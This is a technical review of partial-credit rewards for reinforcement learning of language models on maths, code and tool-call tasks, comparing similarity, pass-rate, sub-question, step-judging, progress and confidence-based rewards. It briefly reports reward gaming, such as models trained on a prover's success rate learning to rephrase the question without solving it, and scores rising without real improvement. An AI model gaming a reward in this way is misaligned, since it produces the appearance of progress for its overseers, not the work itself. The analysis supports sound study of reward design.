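The seven published scores for SRL average 26.9, not 27.6. A score of 55.0 instead of 50.0 on one test would explain the difference, so one of the figures is probably a misprint.

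SRL's published average is about three points higher than RLVR's, but most of that lead comes from small tests with one response per problem. Each AIME has 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points. On AIME 2024, SRL's greedy score was 16.7% and RLVR's was 10.0%, a difference of five correct answers versus three. With 32 responses per problem, SRL's average lead over RLVR shrinks to 0.4 points. For SRL followed by RLVR, the lead shrinks from 3.8 points to 1.2. Minerva Math provides some further support for SRL, which scored 36.4% to RLVR's 33.8%, a difference of about seven problems out of 272.

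The similarity reward may not account for all of the gain either. SRL also shows the model the expert's earlier steps during training, which RLVR does not. Deng and colleagues tested an older method, R³, that starts the model partway through the expert's solution but rewards only a correct final answer. R³'s published average was 26.6, close to SRL's corrected 26.9.

Supervised training, which teaches the model to reproduce the reference token by token, did far worse than any reward-based method. An RL update with a similarity reward only shifts probability among responses the model already produces, so it changes the model more gently. That may be why rewarding resemblance to R1's solutions did not do similar damage. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, benefited similarly from combining the two stages. Its average was 16.4 before training, 17.7 after RLVR and 19.5 after SRL followed by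 RLVR.

SRL discards a group if the standard deviation of its rewards is below a threshold, and keeps sampling until the batch is full. Removing this filter had a surprisingly large effect. The average fell from 27.6 to 24.7, and the 32-response average ended slightly below that of the untrained model. This fits the way GRPO enlarges small differences when it divides by the standard deviation. In a similarity score, those differences are often accidents of wording. This is one comparison from single runs, but requiring a minimum spread of rewards within each group seems a sensible safeguard for any similarity reward.

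Deng and colleagues also applied SRL to software repair, where a step is a command such as a search through the code. They split 5,000 successful runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet into 134,000 exercises for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct. On SWE-bench Verified, the trained model fixed 14.8% of bugs when it received the right files, compared with 5.8% before training. When it had to find the files itself, it fixed 8.6%, compared with 3.2%. SWE-Gym-7B, which learned from demonstrations by supervised training, fixed 8.4% when it received the files and 4.2% when it had to find them. The two models were trained on different demonstrations, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

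*DeepTool* (He, Ding and colleagues, 2026) uses the same ratio for a model that solves mathematics problems by writing and running short programs. As in SRL, the method compares each program with the expert's and does not score the reasoning. A format error gives a reward of 0 instead of SRL's −1. With this change, the four advantages in the example above would be −0.45, 0.45, 1.34 and −1.34, so similarity would influence them more than it does in SRL.

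After supervised training, this reward raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 70.4% to 84.7% on MATH-500 and from 20.4% to 28.6% on the HMMT 2025 competition, but accuracy on AMC 2023 fell from 68.1% to 64.0%. *DeepTool* does not compare the similarity reward with a binary one, so the gains could come from other parts of the training.

In both methods, the model practises each step from a perfect starting point. When it later works alone, it has to continue from its own steps, including the wrong ones. To address this, He and colleagues insert faulty programs and simulated system failures into some of the demonstrations, so that the expert's next step shows how to recover. Without such examples, a high similarity score on individual steps may be a poor indicator of whether the model can complete a solution.

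### Short answers and tool calls

For short answers, a trainer can count shared words without regard to their order. Token-level F1 combines precision, the share of the attempt's words that appear in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that appear in the attempt. It simplifies to

F1 = 2 × (shared words) / (words in attempt + words in reference)

This has the same form as the matching-blocks ratio, with shared words in place of matching blocks.

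He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *What Training Data Teaches RL Memory Agents*, needed such a score to train a model that answers questions about past conversations. They used groups of four attempts and at first rewarded an answer only if it exactly matched the reference. This reward was 0.0 on every step of a run of several hundred steps. The model could still earn up to 0.2 for correct formatting, so formatting was the only thing it could learn. When they replaced exact match with F1, the answer reward reached 0.23 by step 5, with a standard deviation of 0.03.

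Exact match had failed partly because it was too strict. For one question, the reference answer was "Spotify", and a trained model replied that the user had been "using Spotify lately to listen to indie and alternative rock music". A judge model gave this reply full marks, but exact match gives it zero. F1 gives the full fourteen-word reply about 0.13, because thirteen of the words are not in the reference. F1 therefore restores a signal, but part of that signal rewards shorter answers.

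The final results leave it unclear whether the answers improved. On LongMemEval, one of the two test sets, the best training run raised average F1 from 0.141 to 0.155, but the judge model's average rating went from 3.39 to 3.36 out of 5. The run lasted only about 100 updates, so this is weak evidence against F1 as a reward. It does show that the rewarded score can rise without another measure improving.

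Function calls, in which a model asks external software to do something, allow a more precise comparison because they have a fixed structure. Ni, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *STAR*, compare a call with the reference argument by argument:

similarity = (sum of scores for shared arguments) / (number of different arguments in either call)

A numeric or true/false argument scores 1 if it matches exactly and 0 otherwise. A text argument scores between 0 and 1 according to ROUGE-L, a variant of F1 based on the longest series of words that appear in the same order in both texts, with gaps allowed.

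Suppose the reference call books a flight from Paris to Rome for two passengers. An attempt with the right cities but three passengers scores 2/3. An attempt that gets all three arguments right but adds a fourth scores 3/4. Argument order doesn't matter, and a wrong number gets no credit for sharing digits with the right one. If a task needs several calls, the trainer pairs them with the reference calls and adds up the similarities. It then divides by the number of distinct calls across both lists, so missing and surplus calls also lower the reward. A format error gives −1.

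Ni and colleagues tested this reward on Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model that had first learned from a larger one. On ACEBench, a test of function calling, the model scored 39.0 before reinforcement learning, 35.7 after training with a binary reward and 53.0 after training with the graded reward. On a second test, BFCLv3, the model scored almost the same with the two rewards (51.05 and 51.70).

The graded reward was therefore clearly better on only one test, ACEBench, which requires calls in a different notation from the training data. The binary reward may have tied the model too closely to the notation it had practised. Ni and colleagues argue that a binary comparison penalizes valid calls that are written differently from the reference. But a graded score alone was not enough to produce the gain, since two other detailed rewards reached only 40.5 and 40.3 on ACEBench. The benefit of partial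 credit seems to depend heavily on what earns it. Credit for a matching prefix, the opening part of the answer, is particularly risky, as a later section explains.

### How probable is the reference answer?

All these scores look at what the model wrote. A reference-probability reward asks instead how likely the model was to write the reference answer, given the reasoning it had just produced. The trainer lets the model generate its reasoning z, inserts the reference answer y* in place of the model's own answer, and reads off the probability:

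r(z) = π_θ(y* | x, z)

VeriFree, a 2025 method, uses this as the reward. It requires only the reference and one extra pass through the model, so no program has to check answers.

The reward is the expected value of an ordinary binary reward. If the trainer sampled an answer after the reasoning z and gave it 1 for matching y* and 0 otherwise, the expected reward would be π_θ(y* | x, z). Using this expected value instead of a random 0 or 1 keeps the goal of exact-match training but reduces the noise.

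This matters when every attempt fails. Suppose four chains of reasoning give the reference answer probabilities of 0.001, 0.002, 0.02 and 0.0005. If the model samples one answer after each, there is about a 98% chance that all four are wrong and get the same binary reward. The probabilities still differ, and GRPO turns them into advantages of about −0.60, −0.47, 1.73 and −0.66. The third chain gets a large positive advantage because it made the reference answer at least ten times as likely as any other chain did.

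Because the reward depends on the model's own parameters, its gradient has two parts:

∇E[r(z)] = E[ r(z) · ( ∇ log π_θ(z | x) + ∇ log π_θ(y* | x, z) ) ]

The first term in the inner brackets makes useful reasoning more likely. The second trains the model to give the reference answer after that reasoning, with more weight when the answer was already probable. Using r(z) only as a score in GRPO leaves out the second term.

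Long answers are a problem because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01, the product is about 0.008, so one unlikely token almost eliminates the reward. RLPR, a later method from the same year, uses the average of the token probabilities instead, which is 0.60 here. The average is more stable, but it is not the probability of giving the correct answer. It can be high even when the one token that matters, such as the final digit, is very unlikely.

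RLPR also subtracts the score the reference answer gets without any reasoning, so that the model does not earn credit for an answer it could have guessed. GRPO cancels out any amount subtracted from every score in a group, so this step affects the ranking only when combined with another rule, such as RLPR's replacement of negative results with zero.

A reference-probability reward cannot help much if the model is very far from a solution. When the probabilities are around one in ten million, their spread is smaller than a typical ε of one millionth, and the advantages shrink towards zero. Taking logarithms would restore the spread, but with such small probabilities, the ranking could easily reflect whether the reasoning ended in a phrase that leads naturally to a number, rather than progress on the problem.

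The reward is also based on only one form of the answer. If the reference is "1/2", a model that becomes more confident in "0.5" may lose reward. The reward therefore works best for short answers with a single standard form, which an ordinary checker can often handle already.

### When the closest attempt is not the best one

The main objection to similarity rewards is that they can rank worse attempts above better ones. In the earlier example, the correct line `if n > i:` scored 0.56 and the faulty `if i <= n:` scored 0.95. If these were the only two attempts in a group and similarity were the whole reward, GRPO would give the correct one an advantage of −1 and the faulty one +1, so the update would make the correct solution less likely.

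SWE-RL concedes part of this objection, listing as a limitation that its reward compares text rather than function and may stop the model from exploring equivalent solutions. It defends the reward on the grounds that similarity captures partial progress and that the trained model fixed more bugs. The second point carries some weight, because the fixes were judged by tests rather than by similarity. On average, moving towards the reference patches helped more than it hurt, at least compared with rewarding only exact matches.

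Ni and colleagues present graded matching as an answer to the objection, because it gives a valid alternative partial credit where a binary comparison would give it none. This is true only if the binary reward also compares the attempt with a single reference. A checker that runs the call or the program would give a valid alternative full credit, which is more than graded matching would give it.

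Deng and colleagues reduce the problem by starting each exercise from the expert's previous steps. Three steps into a proof, there are fewer sensible ways to continue than there were to begin. The model also has some freedom because its reasoning isn't scored, but the step itself still has to resemble the expert's. They leave to future work how the choice of similarity function affects the result.

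The semantic score in *Nemotron-Cascade* addresses this most directly, because a second model can in principle recognize an equivalent patch and detect a fatal error in a near-copy. Its small advantage over lexical similarity suggests either that such cases were uncommon or that the second model often scored them wrongly. Learned reward models, such as the one in *SWE-RM* (2025), estimate correctness without relying on resemblance to a reference.

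Adding the similarity score to a real correctness check, with a small weight λ, keeps a faulty line from outscoring a correct one. With λ = 0.1, the correct line would get 1.056 and the faulty one 0.095. In an all-failed group there is no correct attempt to punish, but the score may still be higher for a near-copy of the reference than for an unfinished attempt at a different approach that would have worked.

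That preference is acceptable if the model can learn the reference's approach, since it only needs one way to solve the problem. It does harm if the reference relies on a technique beyond the model's ability and the model's own approach was close to succeeding. A near-copy can also miss the hardest part of the problem. `<` and `<=` differ by one character, but choosing between them may be the whole difficulty. Similarity gives the model 95% of the reward before it has made that choice, and little more for getting it right.

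## How can failed attempts be ranked without comparing them to a solution?

Similarity scores can penalize an attempt for taking a different route from the reference, even when that route is sound. The methods below instead score an attempt by how many tests it passes, how far its reasoning gets before the first mistake, how much each step improves the chance of finishing, or how confident the model was in its wrong answer. None of them rewards resemblance to a particular text, but two still use a known answer or solution, either to write sub-questions or to help a judge find mistakes. The next section covers scores from trained reward models.

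### Counting passed tests

Programming problems usually come with a set of tests, each of which runs the program on one input and checks the output. The binary reward is 1 only if the program passes every test. The pass rate gives partial credit:

s = (tests passed) / (total tests)

Suppose a problem has ten tests and four attempts pass 0, 3, 3 and 7 of them. All four get a binary reward of 0. If the reward is the pass rate instead, they get 0, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.7, with a mean of 0.325 and a standard deviation of about 0.249, so GRPO gives them advantages of −1.31, −0.10, −0.10 and 1.51. The two middle attempts get the same advantage even if they pass different tests, or if one of them is one character away from a full solution.

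If we rank attempts by pass rate, we assume that a program that passes more tests is closer to passing them all. This is reasonable when the tests cover separate features that a programmer could fix one at a time. It is wrong for a slow program that handles every small input but could never handle the large ones, and for a program that always prints "no" and so passes every test whose answer is "no". The pass rate can also underrate an attempt, since a correct algorithm that prints its result in the wrong format may pass no tests.

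In an example from *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the problem asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other numbers, modulo 12345. One attempt multiplied everything together and divided by each number. It ran out of time because the numbers grew too large, but it passed 84% of the tests and got a high advantage. Another attempt, which the researchers consider closer to a full solution, contained a logical error and passed fewer tests, so the update made it less likely.

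They also trained three models with each reward, using 16 attempts per problem and 768 training steps. The pass rate replaced the binary reward rather than adding a small amount to it. One comparison used RLOO, a training rule that subtracts the other attempts' average reward from each attempt's reward and does not divide by the standard deviation. The results below are averages over two sets of programming problems, 403 in total.

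| Model and training rule | One attempt: binary | One attempt: pass rate | Any of 16 attempts: binary | Any of 16 attempts: pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

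The pass-rate reward never produced a clear gain, and in all four comparisons it lowered the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts. Each difference is only seven to nine problems and could be chance, but a real benefit is unlikely because all four went the same way. In the first comparison, the pass-rate reward sped up early training but later lost its lead. This early gain was weaker under RLOO, perhaps because RLOO does not enlarge the small differences between partial passes.

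The pass rate did not help the model solve new problems either. Of 3,521 training tasks, the two versions of the DeepSeek model trained with GRPO both solved 2,650 and both failed 774. Each version alone solved about half of the remaining 97. Using the pass rate for the first third of training and the binary reward afterwards gave almost the same results as using the binary reward throughout (40.6% with one attempt and 57.8% with 16).

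A lack of variation doesn't explain this, since 77.5% of the groups with any difference in reward contained at least three distinct pass rates. Li and colleagues tested whether the updates made correct programs more likely, using 392 problems on which every attempt in a group had failed but a stronger model had found a correct program. One small GRPO update based on the pass rates barely changed the correct program's probability. When they added a rewritten version of that program to the group, the probability rose noticeably.

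This experiment measures movement towards one program written by another model, so it could miss progress towards a different correct program. The comparison also favors the rewritten version, which closely resembles the program whose probability was measured. Still, the result agrees with the training runs.

A judge model then sorted the failed attempts into those that a small fix could repair and those with a deeper problem, such as an inefficient method or a different core algorithm. In 116 of the 318 problems with both kinds of attempt (36.5%), the best attempt with a deeper problem passed more tests than the best repairable one. In 57.4% of all 392 problems, at least one attempt with a deeper problem had a positive advantage while at least one repairable attempt had a negative one. The second figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because one such pair among 16 attempts is enough for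 a problem to count. The judge also treated a different algorithm as a fault, although some different algorithms would work. The pass rate therefore seems to contain some information about progress, but too little to guide training reliably.

### Sub-questions that must be solved in order

A trainer can choose intermediate goals more carefully than by taking them from a set of tests. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks a mathematics problem into a chain of sub-questions, each with an answer that a program can check. A teacher model with access to the final answer writes the chain before training. The model being trained sees the questions but not the answers.

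During training, the model first makes eight attempts at the original problem. If fewer than half succeed, the trainer discards them and samples eight new attempts from a prompt that lists the sub-questions before the main problem. Let m be the number of sub-questions and L the number answered correctly in a row, counting from the first. The reward is

R = β · L/m + (1 − β) · [all m sub-answers and the main answer are correct]

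The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and β is 0.5. With four sub-questions, an attempt that gets the first, second and fourth right has L = 2 and earns 0.25. The fourth answer earns nothing because the model may have guessed it. An attempt with all four sub-answers right and the main answer wrong earns 0.5. An attempt that gets the main answer right but the first sub-question wrong earns 0, so this reward can rank a wrong main answer above a correct one.

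The method assumes that solving more of the chain of sub-questions brings the model closer to the final answer. In a test on 755 problems with four sub-questions each, the untrained model's accuracy on the main problem rose with the number of sub-questions it answered correctly in a row.

Liu and colleagues also define a measure of how often a reward gives GRPO something to learn from:

η_R = share of problems whose group has Var(R) > 0

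For a binary reward, η_R is one minus the share of uniform groups, or about 41% in the run by Yu and colleagues. The sub-question reward raises η_R because attempts often get different distances along the chain, and η_R stayed above the GRPO baseline during training. But η_R measures only whether rewards vary within a group, and random scores would vary too.

The accuracy results are therefore more informative. They come from Qwen3-8B-Instruct, which was trained on 2,400 problems and evaluated on four tests of mathematics and science. The variants below separate the effect of the reward from that of the easier prompt.

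| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO on the original problems | 55.80% |
| Sub-questions in the prompt, reward for the final answer only | 57.63% |
| Reward for each correct sub-answer, in any order | 60.19% |
| Reward for correct sub-answers in order | 65.86% |

Most of the ten-point gain comes from the reward, particularly from requiring the answers in order. The baseline received at least as many parameter updates, though the sub-question method samples a second set of attempts for every hard problem. Accuracy rose from 53.58% to 62.36% with training problems from another source.

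The gain depends on when the trainer switches to sub-questions. On the second set of problems, switching whenever fewer than 75% of attempts succeeded, instead of 50%, reduced accuracy to 54.24%, barely better than GRPO. There is also little evidence that the model could solve problems that had been out of reach. With 128 attempts per problem, the sub-question method solved one more problem than GRPO on each half of AIME 2025 and the same number on AIME 2024. (A second stage of SCOPE-RL, which makes correct solutions more concise, does not affect failed attempts.)

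### Finding the first wrong step

Even when a problem has no sub-questions, a response with a wrong final answer can contain many correct steps. Yu and colleagues had a language model check each step of responses to 500 MATH problems without knowing whether the final answer was right. It judged 51.5% of the steps in the responses with wrong answers to be correct. Ordinary GRPO discourages all of those steps when another attempt in the group succeeds.

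Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Guided Policy Optimization*, use a judge model to give credit for correct work. The judge reads a failed attempt in order and looks for the first real mistake. The score, which they call the reasoning trajectory score (RTS), is the share of steps before that mistake. If an attempt has five steps and the first mistake is in the fourth, its score is 3/5. The judge examines each attempt several times and a majority vote settles where the mistake is. The reward for a wrong answer is then

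R = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(RTS − γ)))

Here β controls how steeply the reward rises and γ sets its midpoint. The paper gives the values 10 and 0.5 without making clear which is which, but the midpoint falls within the score's range only if β = 10 and γ = 0.5. Scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 then become rewards of 0.05, 0.27, 0.73 and 0.95. GRPO then normalizes these rewards into advantages of −1.26, −0.64, 0.64 and 1.26.

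In the experiments, the trainer used the judge only during the first three of twelve passes through the data, and only for groups in which every attempt failed. The second restriction matters because a reward of 0.95 for a wrong answer would be alarming in a group that also contained a correct one. The trainer also showed the judge a reference solution, so the method needs a known solution, although the judge doesn't have to solve the problem itself.

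Ranking attempts by this score assumes that a longer correct opening means a better attempt. Restating the question in several harmless steps or stopping soon after the mistake would also raise the score. The signal disappears again if every attempt goes wrong at the same relative point, although Chen and colleagues rarely saw this.

Their theory covers a problem with two steps. Let p be the probability that the model gets the first step right, and q the probability that it then gets the second step right. A wrong first step always leads to failure. The binary reward is 1 only if both steps are right, while the graded reward also gives 1/2 for a correct first step followed by a wrong second one. With groups of two attempts, the average pushes towards the correct choices are

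| Reward | Push on the first step | Push on the second step |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | ½ p(1 − p)q | ½ pq(1 − q) |
| Graded | ½ p(1 − p) | ½ p²q(1 − q) |

The binary reward reinforces the first step only when the second also succeeds, which explains the extra factor q. If q is 1%, the graded reward pushes the first step 100 times as hard as the binary reward does. But it pushes the second step less, by a factor of p. When an attempt that fails at the second step scores higher than one that fails at the first, the update reinforces the whole attempt, including its wrong second step.

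Chen and colleagues proved that, starting from p = q = 1/2, both rewards eventually lead to certain success and the graded reward gives a higher success rate after every update. The lead is small at first, with one update raising the success rate from 25% to 29.0% with the graded reward and 28.2% with the binary one. The proof assumes a perfect judge, average updates without sampling noise, and no clipping. The formulas suggest a larger benefit on harder problems, but the theorem only covers a problem that the model already solves a quarter of the time.

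In the main experiments, five models trained on past AIME problems and took nine mathematics tests.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | With judged steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 62.9 | 63.7 | 64.9–66.2, depending on the judge |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 51.6 | 53.1 | 53.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 39.9 | 40.1 | 41.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 43.7 | 44.4 | 45.6 |
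| QwQ-32B | 78.8 | 79.2 | 80.2 |

(The published average for the 32B Qwen2.5 model is 45.06, but its nine scores average 45.6.)

Judging steps raised every average score by 0.7 to 2.5 points over GRPO, but did not improve results on every test. The Llama model scored lower than with GRPO on both AIME 2024 and AIME 2025, the tests most like its training problems. Chen and colleagues report that the method helps least when failed attempts are short, noisy or wrong from the start. This is a serious limitation for very hard problems, where a model may not produce any correct first steps to build on.

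A separate experiment trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct only on groups in which every attempt failed. Accuracy rose from 64.2% to 69.5% on AMC 2023 and from 17.1% to 20.4% on AIME 2024, while it fell slightly on MATH-500, from 83.6% to 83.0%. The gains suggest that the ranking of failures contains useful information, but a comparison with randomly ranked failures would have been a stronger test.

### Rewarding the change made by each step

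The judge's score applies to a whole attempt, so the wrong steps in a relatively good failure receive the same advantage as the correct ones. A progress reward scores each step separately. Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, define it with the help of a second policy, the prover, which tries to finish the solution from any point. If s is the problem and the steps so far, and a is the next step, the reward is

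A^μ(s, a) = Q^μ(s, a) − V^μ(s)

V^μ(s) is the probability that the prover μ reaches the correct answer from state s, and Q^μ(s, a) is that probability after step a. A step that raises the prover's chance from 20% to 50% earns 0.3, and if the next step lowers it to 10%, that step earns −0.4.

These rewards can't rank whole failed attempts. Once an attempt has ended in a wrong answer, its chance of success is zero, so the progress rewards for every failed attempt at a problem x add up to the same total, 0 − V^μ(x). The method gets its signal by applying each reward only to its own step. The update weights each step by Q^π(s, a) + α A^μ(s, a), where Q^π is the model's own chance of success after the step and α corresponds to λ.

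The choice of prover is critical. The model in training is a poor choice because its chance of solving a hard problem is close to zero before and after nearly every step. Even on easier problems, ordinary policy-gradient training already rewards steps that improve the model's own chances, so a separate reward for that progress adds nothing new. A very strong prover is also a poor choice because it can solve the problem from almost any point in an attempt, so even a useless or mistaken step barely changes its chances.

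One way to adjust a prover's strength is to let the model finish K times and count a success if any answer is correct. If the model's own chance of success is Q, the prover's chance is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The right strength depends on the problem. Suppose the model would succeed 30% of the time after a good step and 10% of the time after a poor one. With K = 4, the prover's chances are 76% and 34%, a gap of 42 percentage points. With K = 32, they are almost 100% and 97%, a gap of 3 points. On a much harder problem, where the model's chances are 0.3% and 0.1%, even K = 4 gives a gap of less than one point.

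Setlur and colleagues proved a lower bound on how much one small update improves the model, assuming these probabilities are known exactly. The bound grows with the variance of the prover's progress rewards across the steps the model might take, and shrinks if the prover's ranking of steps conflicts with the model's own advantages. A prover weaker than the model can still give rewards that vary enough across steps and rank the steps without such a conflict. In a toy task where the model had to produce a hidden sequence, only provers of intermediate strength helped.

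The prover's chance of success, Q^μ, is not a safe reward unless only the change in it is rewarded. Otherwise, a step that merely repeats the question still earns a high reward if the chance was already high after the previous step. When the researchers trained with Q^μ as the reward and a strong prover, the models learned to rephrase the question without ever solving it.

Computing progress exactly would require many completions from every step, so the researchers trained a separate model to predict it from sampled completions. They then trained Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters on MATH. Adding progress rewards raised test accuracy by about 7 percentage points over outcome rewards alone, and the models learned about six times as fast. The 2B starting model was the best prover for both sizes, even though the models being trained soon surpassed it.

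The starting 2B model failed some problems in all 256 attempts. After training with progress rewards, it also solved more of these problems than the model trained on outcomes alone. This is better evidence of new ability than a rise in average accuracy. However, progress rewards failed in a graph-search test described in a later section.

### Penalizing confident mistakes

Feng, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Waste Mistakes*, rank failures without tests, a judge or a prover. Their method, LENS (Likelihood Estimation with Negative Samples), uses the probability that the model assigned to each response, and gives confident wrong answers less reward than hesitant ones. They derive this from maximum likelihood, the principle of choosing the parameters that make the observed data most probable:

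1. Suppose an ideal model divides its probability equally among all the correct answers to a question. Let D be the share each one receives. With two correct answers, D = 0.5.
2. For this ideal model, π(y | x)/D is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a model in training, treat π_θ(y | x)/D as its estimate of the probability that answer y is correct.
3. The checker's mark r then has the log-likelihood r · log(π_θ/D) + (1 − r) · log(1 − π_θ/D).
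4. The gradient of this expression is [r − (1 − r) · π_θ/(D − π_θ)] · ∇ log π_θ.

The bracketed term replaces the reward in the ordinary policy gradient. A correct answer still gets 1, but a wrong answer gets −π_θ/(D − π_θ) instead of 0. If D is 0.5, a wrong answer with probability 0.1 gets −0.25, and one with probability 0.3 gets −1.5.

The practical version differs from this derivation. The probability of a long response depends mostly on its length, so Feng and colleagues use the geometric mean of its token probabilities instead. An all-failed group has no correct answers for estimating D, so they set D to twice the largest of these means and divide the penalties by the group size. They also subtract only the group's mean and multiply the result by 0.25.

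Suppose four failed attempts have mean token probabilities of 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. Their rewards are −0.250, −0.224, −0.200 and −0.179, and their final advantages range from −0.009 to 0.009. A single success among four attempts would get an advantage of about 1.73. LENS therefore keeps its updates small when every attempt in a group fails.

This ranking doesn't directly measure how close an attempt came to the answer. A fluent solution with one arithmetic slip may rank below an incoherent response because the model assigned the incoherent one a lower probability. LENS works more by encouraging exploration. It shifts probability away from the mistakes the model makes most often, which helps if those mistakes leave too little probability for a correct approach.

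The main experiments used 16 attempts per problem and tested the models on MATH. The results are averages of two runs.

| Model | Training | One attempt | Any of 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | GRPO | 54.09% | 72.70% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | LENS | 56.63% | 75.34% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | GRPO | 67.06% | 82.67% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | LENS | 68.59% | 84.44% |

The gains were larger on the two hardest levels of MATH. LENS changes the rewards of wrong answers in mixed groups as well as in all-failed groups, so a further experiment with the Llama model and different training data tested the two changes separately. Accuracy with one attempt was 56.88% for GRPO, 57.42% when LENS changed rewards only in mixed groups, 58.14% when it changed them only in all-failed groups and 58.64% when it changed them in both.

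All-failed groups thus accounted for more of the gain than mixed ones. They made up nearly 45% of groups early in GRPO training and about 35% at the end, so many small updates could add up. But these figures come from single runs, and a difference of 1.26 points is modest for updates this small. Without a shuffled control, it is also unclear whether penalizing the confident mistakes in particular helped.

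## How is the extra reward combined with the correctness check?

A trainer who has a score for failed attempts still has to combine it with the binary reward. On hard problems, two things matter most: whether a wrong attempt can rank above a right one, and whether an all-failed group gets a signal from the score. ("Right" here means that the checker accepted the attempt.)

| Combination | Can a wrong attempt outrank a right one? | Does an all-failed group get a signal? |
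|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Only if λ times the difference in scores exceeds 1 | Yes |
| Bonus for correct attempts only | No | No |
| Separate ranges for right and wrong attempts | No, if the ranges don't overlap | Yes |
| Separate normalization of each reward | Yes, unless the score has a small weight | Yes |
| Weighted sum that fades out | Less and less easily as λ falls | Yes, until λ reaches zero |

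### Weighted sums

In the plain sum R = r + λs, a wrong attempt outranks a right one only if

λ(s_wrong − s_right) > 1

If the score lies between 0 and 1, any λ below 1 prevents a failed attempt from earning more reward than a correct one. But when every attempt in a group fails, λ has no effect, because GRPO cancels it by dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

A reward model, a network trained on pairs of responses to give the better one a higher number, is harder to add safely because its scores have no fixed limits. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on weighted sums of the scores from a binary checker and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. The sums gave little or no improvement over the checker alone. With weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 on the checker, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 57.6%, 58.7%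 and 55.9%, compared with 58.3% for the checker alone. On HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems whose answers are hard for a program to check, the sums scored between 60.2% and 61.4%, compared with 61.0% for the checker alone.

Tao and colleagues blame the poor results on mixing noisy scores with correctness. Assuming the reward model got the rest of the weight, a wrong attempt could outrank a right one if the reward model scored it more than 0.11, 1 or 9 points higher, depending on the checker's weight. The paper does not give the scale of the added scores, but this reward model's raw scores often differ by several points. But misranking can't be the whole explanation, because the sum with the most weight on the checker did worst on the four ordinary tests.

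### Bonuses for correct attempts only

A trainer can rule out misranking by paying the extra reward only to attempts that the checker accepts. Zheng, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't*, do this with a score called Gradient-Aligned Reward (GAR), which compares a correct attempt with an expert's solution by how each would change the model:

1. The trainer feeds the attempt back through the model. For each token, it calculates how the error in predicting that token would respond to small changes in the model's last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.
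2. It multiplies these gradients by the hidden state, number by number, and averages the results over the attempt. This gives one vector.
3. It computes a second vector from the expert's solution in the same way.
4. The score b is the cosine similarity of the two vectors, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

The idea is that two solutions with the same underlying reasoning should push the model in similar directions, even if the wording differs. On six problems where correct attempts used clearly different methods, those with the expert's method had an average similarity of 0.45 and the others 0.13. The reward is

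- 1 + β · max(0, b − b̄) + p for a correct attempt
- p for a wrong attempt

Here b̄ is the average similarity of the correct attempts in the group, β is 0.5, and p is zero or a small penalty for bad formatting. Suppose two of four attempts are correct, with similarities of 0.45 and 0.13. Their rewards are 1.08 and 1, and GRPO gives the four attempts advantages of 1.08, 0.92, −1.00 and −1.00. Both correct attempts stay far ahead of the wrong ones. (The one exception is a correct answer in an invalid format, which gets only the penalty and can therefore rank below a well-formatted wrong answer.)

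When every attempt in a group fails, none gets a similarity score. If all the attempts are well formatted, the group gives no training signal, as with a binary reward. If some are badly formatted, the model learns only about formatting. GAR therefore cannot help with a problem until the model has solved it at least once.

The bonus matters most when every attempt succeeds. Zheng and colleagues prove that, apart from the format penalty, GAR never reduces a correct attempt's reward below 1. But GRPO trains on advantages, which this guarantee doesn't cover. If all four attempts are correct and have similarities of 0.45, 0.45, 0.13 and 0.13, the rewards are 1.08, 1.08, 1 and 1, and the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. GRPO then discourages the two correct attempts that used another method as strongly as it would discourage wrong answers in a group where half the attempts were wrong.

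GAR nevertheless improved results. Zheng and colleagues trained on about 10,000 problems, with 16 attempts at each, and averaged ten runs. Across four competition-level tests, average single-attempt accuracy rose from 5.3% with GRPO to 6.4% with GAR for Qwen3-4B-Base, and from 5.9% to 7.1% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts also rose on every test, so favoring the expert's method did not visibly narrow the range of problems the models could solve. With the similarity reward alone and no outcome reward, accuracy on AIME 2026 fell well below the GRPO baseline.

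### Separate ranges for right and wrong attempts

Tao and colleagues' own method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), uses the reward model to rank the wrong attempts among themselves and the right attempts among themselves. It rescales the reward-model score s separately in each set:

- −α + 2α · (s − min) / (max − min + ε) for a wrong attempt
- (1 − β) + 2β · (s − min) / (max − min + ε) for a right attempt

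For a wrong attempt, the minimum and maximum come from the wrong attempts at the same problem, and for a right attempt, they come from the right ones. Wrong attempts therefore get rewards between −α and α, and right attempts between 1 − β and 1 + β. With α = β = 0.05, the best wrong attempt gets 0.05 and the worst right attempt gets 0.95. The paper allows α and β to be as large as 1, but the ranges do not overlap only if α + β is less than 1.

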